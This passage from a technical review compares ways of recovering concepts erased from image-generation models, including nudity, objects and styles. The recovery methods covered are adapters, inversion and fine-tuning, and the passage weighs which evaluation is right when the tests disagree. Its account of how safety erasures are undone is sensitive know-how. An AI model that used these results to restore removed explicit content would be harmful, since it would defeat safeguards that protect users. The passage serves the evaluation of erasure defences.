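Polowczyk and colleagues tested whether the adapter restores nudity that the erased model still encodes or adds it from the training pictures. They trained an adapter for ESD on pictures of naked men only, then generated 100 images of women. The detector found female breasts 158 times, up from 39 before training and equal to the count for the original model. Since the training pictures didn't show female breasts, the erased model must have supplied much of their appearance. In the reverse experiment, detections of male genitalia rose from 1 to 22, close to the original model's 24. But the generated images of men also had 17 detections of female genitalia, compared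 with 6 for the original model, so the adapter apparently carried over some content from its training pictures.

A single pair of pictures gave a higher rate than six pairs (83.1% compared with 67.0%). This could mean that the model needed very little new information. But the FID was also much worse with one pair (31.9 compared with 22.1), so the adapter may have overfitted.

#### Short-term and long-term forgetting

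Polowczyk and colleagues call forgetting short-term when the erased concept is easy to bring back and long-term when it is hard to bring back. For nudity, they put FMN, SPM and ESD in the short-term group and MACE, SalUn, AdvUnlearn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands in the long-term group. They think short-term forgetting breaks the link between the words and the picture, while long-term forgetting replaces what the model had learned.

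To compare methods that start from different rates, they calculate the share of the lost ability that MemoRa restores:

$$\text{share restored}=\frac{\text{rate after MemoRa}-\text{rate before}}{\text{original model's rate}-\text{rate before}}$$

For ESD and nudity, this share is (68.3 − 20.4)/(100 − 20.4), or 60%. SalUn's share is 8% for nudity but 85% for parachutes, so the same method would count as long-term for one concept and short-term for the other. The labels describe a particular edited model and concept, and can't be used to rank erasure methods in general.

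Polowczyk and colleagues say the two groups also respond differently to plain inversion. In the one comparison they show, the ESD model reproduces the forbidden picture, while the MACE model deflects the path toward a different picture. But TINA+ recovered both nudity and Van Gogh more often from MACE than from ESD, which doesn't support this contrast. TINA+ uses the null text and a more exact inversion, so MACE's deflection may depend on the prompt or on inversion error.

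### Models that erasure has broken

The zeros for EraseDiff and Scissorhands provide little information about nudity because these models, with FIDs of 233 and 129, could no longer produce normal pictures of everyday scenes. Polowczyk and colleagues report that EraseDiff generated a clothed person whatever the prompt.

MemoRa partly repaired EraseDiff, lowering its FID to 59. Optimized prompts then produced nudity in 47% of cases, up from 2% before the repair. Some of EraseDiff's original resistance must therefore have come from general damage, unless the adapter taught the model about nudity. Scissorhands remained badly damaged after training, so its 0% result doesn't show whether any knowledge of nudity survived.

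Inversion suggests the opposite. Rusanovsky and colleagues reconstructed images of nudity with EraseDiff and Scissorhands models in every case, though the seeds lay unusually far from random noise. The two teams may have used different copies of these models, but successfully inverting a model that can barely generate an ordinary scene is poor evidence that it can still generate nudity, as with the untrained network.

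### Recovery by further training

Fine-tuning can bring an erased concept back within minutes. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tested this on ESD and UCE models with ten kinds of object. One method reversed ESD's training target for 200 steps, and the other used DreamBooth, which fits a model to a few example pictures, for 500 steps. A classifier recognized the object in 74.9% of the original model's images. For ESD, the rate was 0.5% before fine-tuning, 76.7% after the reversed training and 47.0% after DreamBooth. For UCE, the rates were 11.2%, 48.8% and 58.3%. The reversed training therefore worked better on ESD, and DreamBooth worked better on UCE. Fine-tuning can also teach a concept instead of reviving it. DreamBooth raised the UCE model's rate for chain saws from 0% to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.3%. It's also unclear whether the reversed target comes from the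 erased model or the original one. If it comes from the original, the training may just copy the lost ability back.

In *LURE*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored several concepts at once, using three pictures of each and 1,000 training steps. After UCE had erased four classes together, English springer spaniels rose from 0% to 92.0% of images and parachutes from 0% to 95.8%, both close to the original model's rates. With RECE, both rose from 0% to about 80%. The method screens pictures as it makes them, using a classifier trained on real examples, and this inflates some of the rates. In another experiment, tench reached 69.6% with the screening and 36.2% without it, while plain joint training reached 13.2%. Whether the same erased model appears to have lost a concept can therefore depend on the training recipe. Sun and colleagues conclude that erasure leaves the underlying knowledge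 in place, but they did not test the method on a concept the original model had never learned. If such a concept took just as little training, the quick recovery of spaniels would not show that erasure had left knowledge of them in place.

### Which test is wrong when they disagree?

For objects, MemoRa's ranking of the erasure methods has almost nothing in common with inversion's. The table compares TINA+'s averages with the average share that MemoRa restored for parachutes, churches and garbage trucks. The TINA+ averages also include tench, and the teams may have used different copies of the models.

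| Method | Recovered by TINA+ | Share restored by MemoRa |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 89.5% | 72% |
| SPM | 86.5% | 54% |
| Scissorhands | 86% | 1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 85% | 10% |
| EraseDiff | 84.5% | 40% |
| SalUn | 82.5% | 66% |
| ESD | 78% | 67% |

The rank correlation between the columns is −0.04. ESD is the hardest of the seven for TINA+ and the second easiest for MemoRa. The exact order is partly chance, because there are only seven methods and their TINA+ rates are so close. But chance does not explain why the TINA+ rates all fall within 12 points of each other while MemoRa's range from 1% to 72%.

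MemoRa gives a misleading result for AdvUnlearn, which Polowczyk and colleagues describe as a method that trains the text encoder. If so, the denoiser still contains everything it had learned about churches and parachutes. Yet MemoRa restored only 18% of the lost ability for churches and 4% for parachutes, and the team concluded that the original knowledge had been replaced. More likely, the edited text encoder no longer represents the concept's name in a form the denoiser can use. A low MemoRa score can therefore mean that the link between the name and the visual knowledge is hard to rebuild, even when that knowledge is complete. Inversion under the null text gives the right result here because it doesn't use the name, but it might have given the same result for a denoiser that had lost the concept.

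**STEREO** is harder to judge. For objects, it resists both inversion and the probes more than ESD does, but the recovery rates differ widely. TINA+ recovered 72.5% of the targets, while extra noise recovered 1.1% and the guiding classifier 5.8%. The two probes together recovered 20.3%, which suggests that some knowledge survives, though part of that recovery may come from the classifier. STEREO's damage to unrelated concepts could account for some of its resistance.

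ESD is the clearest case of an erasure method that leaves knowledge of the concept in the model. Adding extra noise recovers erased objects without any example pictures, and MemoRa's experiment with men and women recovers details that were not in the training pictures. Inversion leads to the same conclusion, but these results support it on their own.

Two other tests by Lu and colleagues suggest why inversion separates the methods so poorly. The methods looked most alike when the test supplied most of the picture, and an inverted seed can supply nearly all of it. In the first test, they masked the central fifth of a picture and had each erased model fill it in. A classifier given the whole picture recognized the concept in 62% to 69% of cases for all seven methods, compared with 78% for the original model. In the second, the original model began a picture and the erased model finished it.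 When the original model did the first 10 of 50 steps, recognition ranged from 3% for gradient ascent to 62% for UCE. When it did only the first five, recognition ranged from 1% to 43%, and STEREO's rate fell from 21% to 3%.

Gradient ascent would be a useful test of this explanation because it scores below 5% on both probes that supply no example picture, even when they are combined. None of the inversion studies includes it. If TINA+ recovered churches from a gradient-ascent model as often as from an ESD model, its recovery rate would be weak evidence of what the other tests measure. A much lower rate would suggest that inversion can detect a deep loss of the concept, provided that the same model still rebuilt unrelated pictures well.
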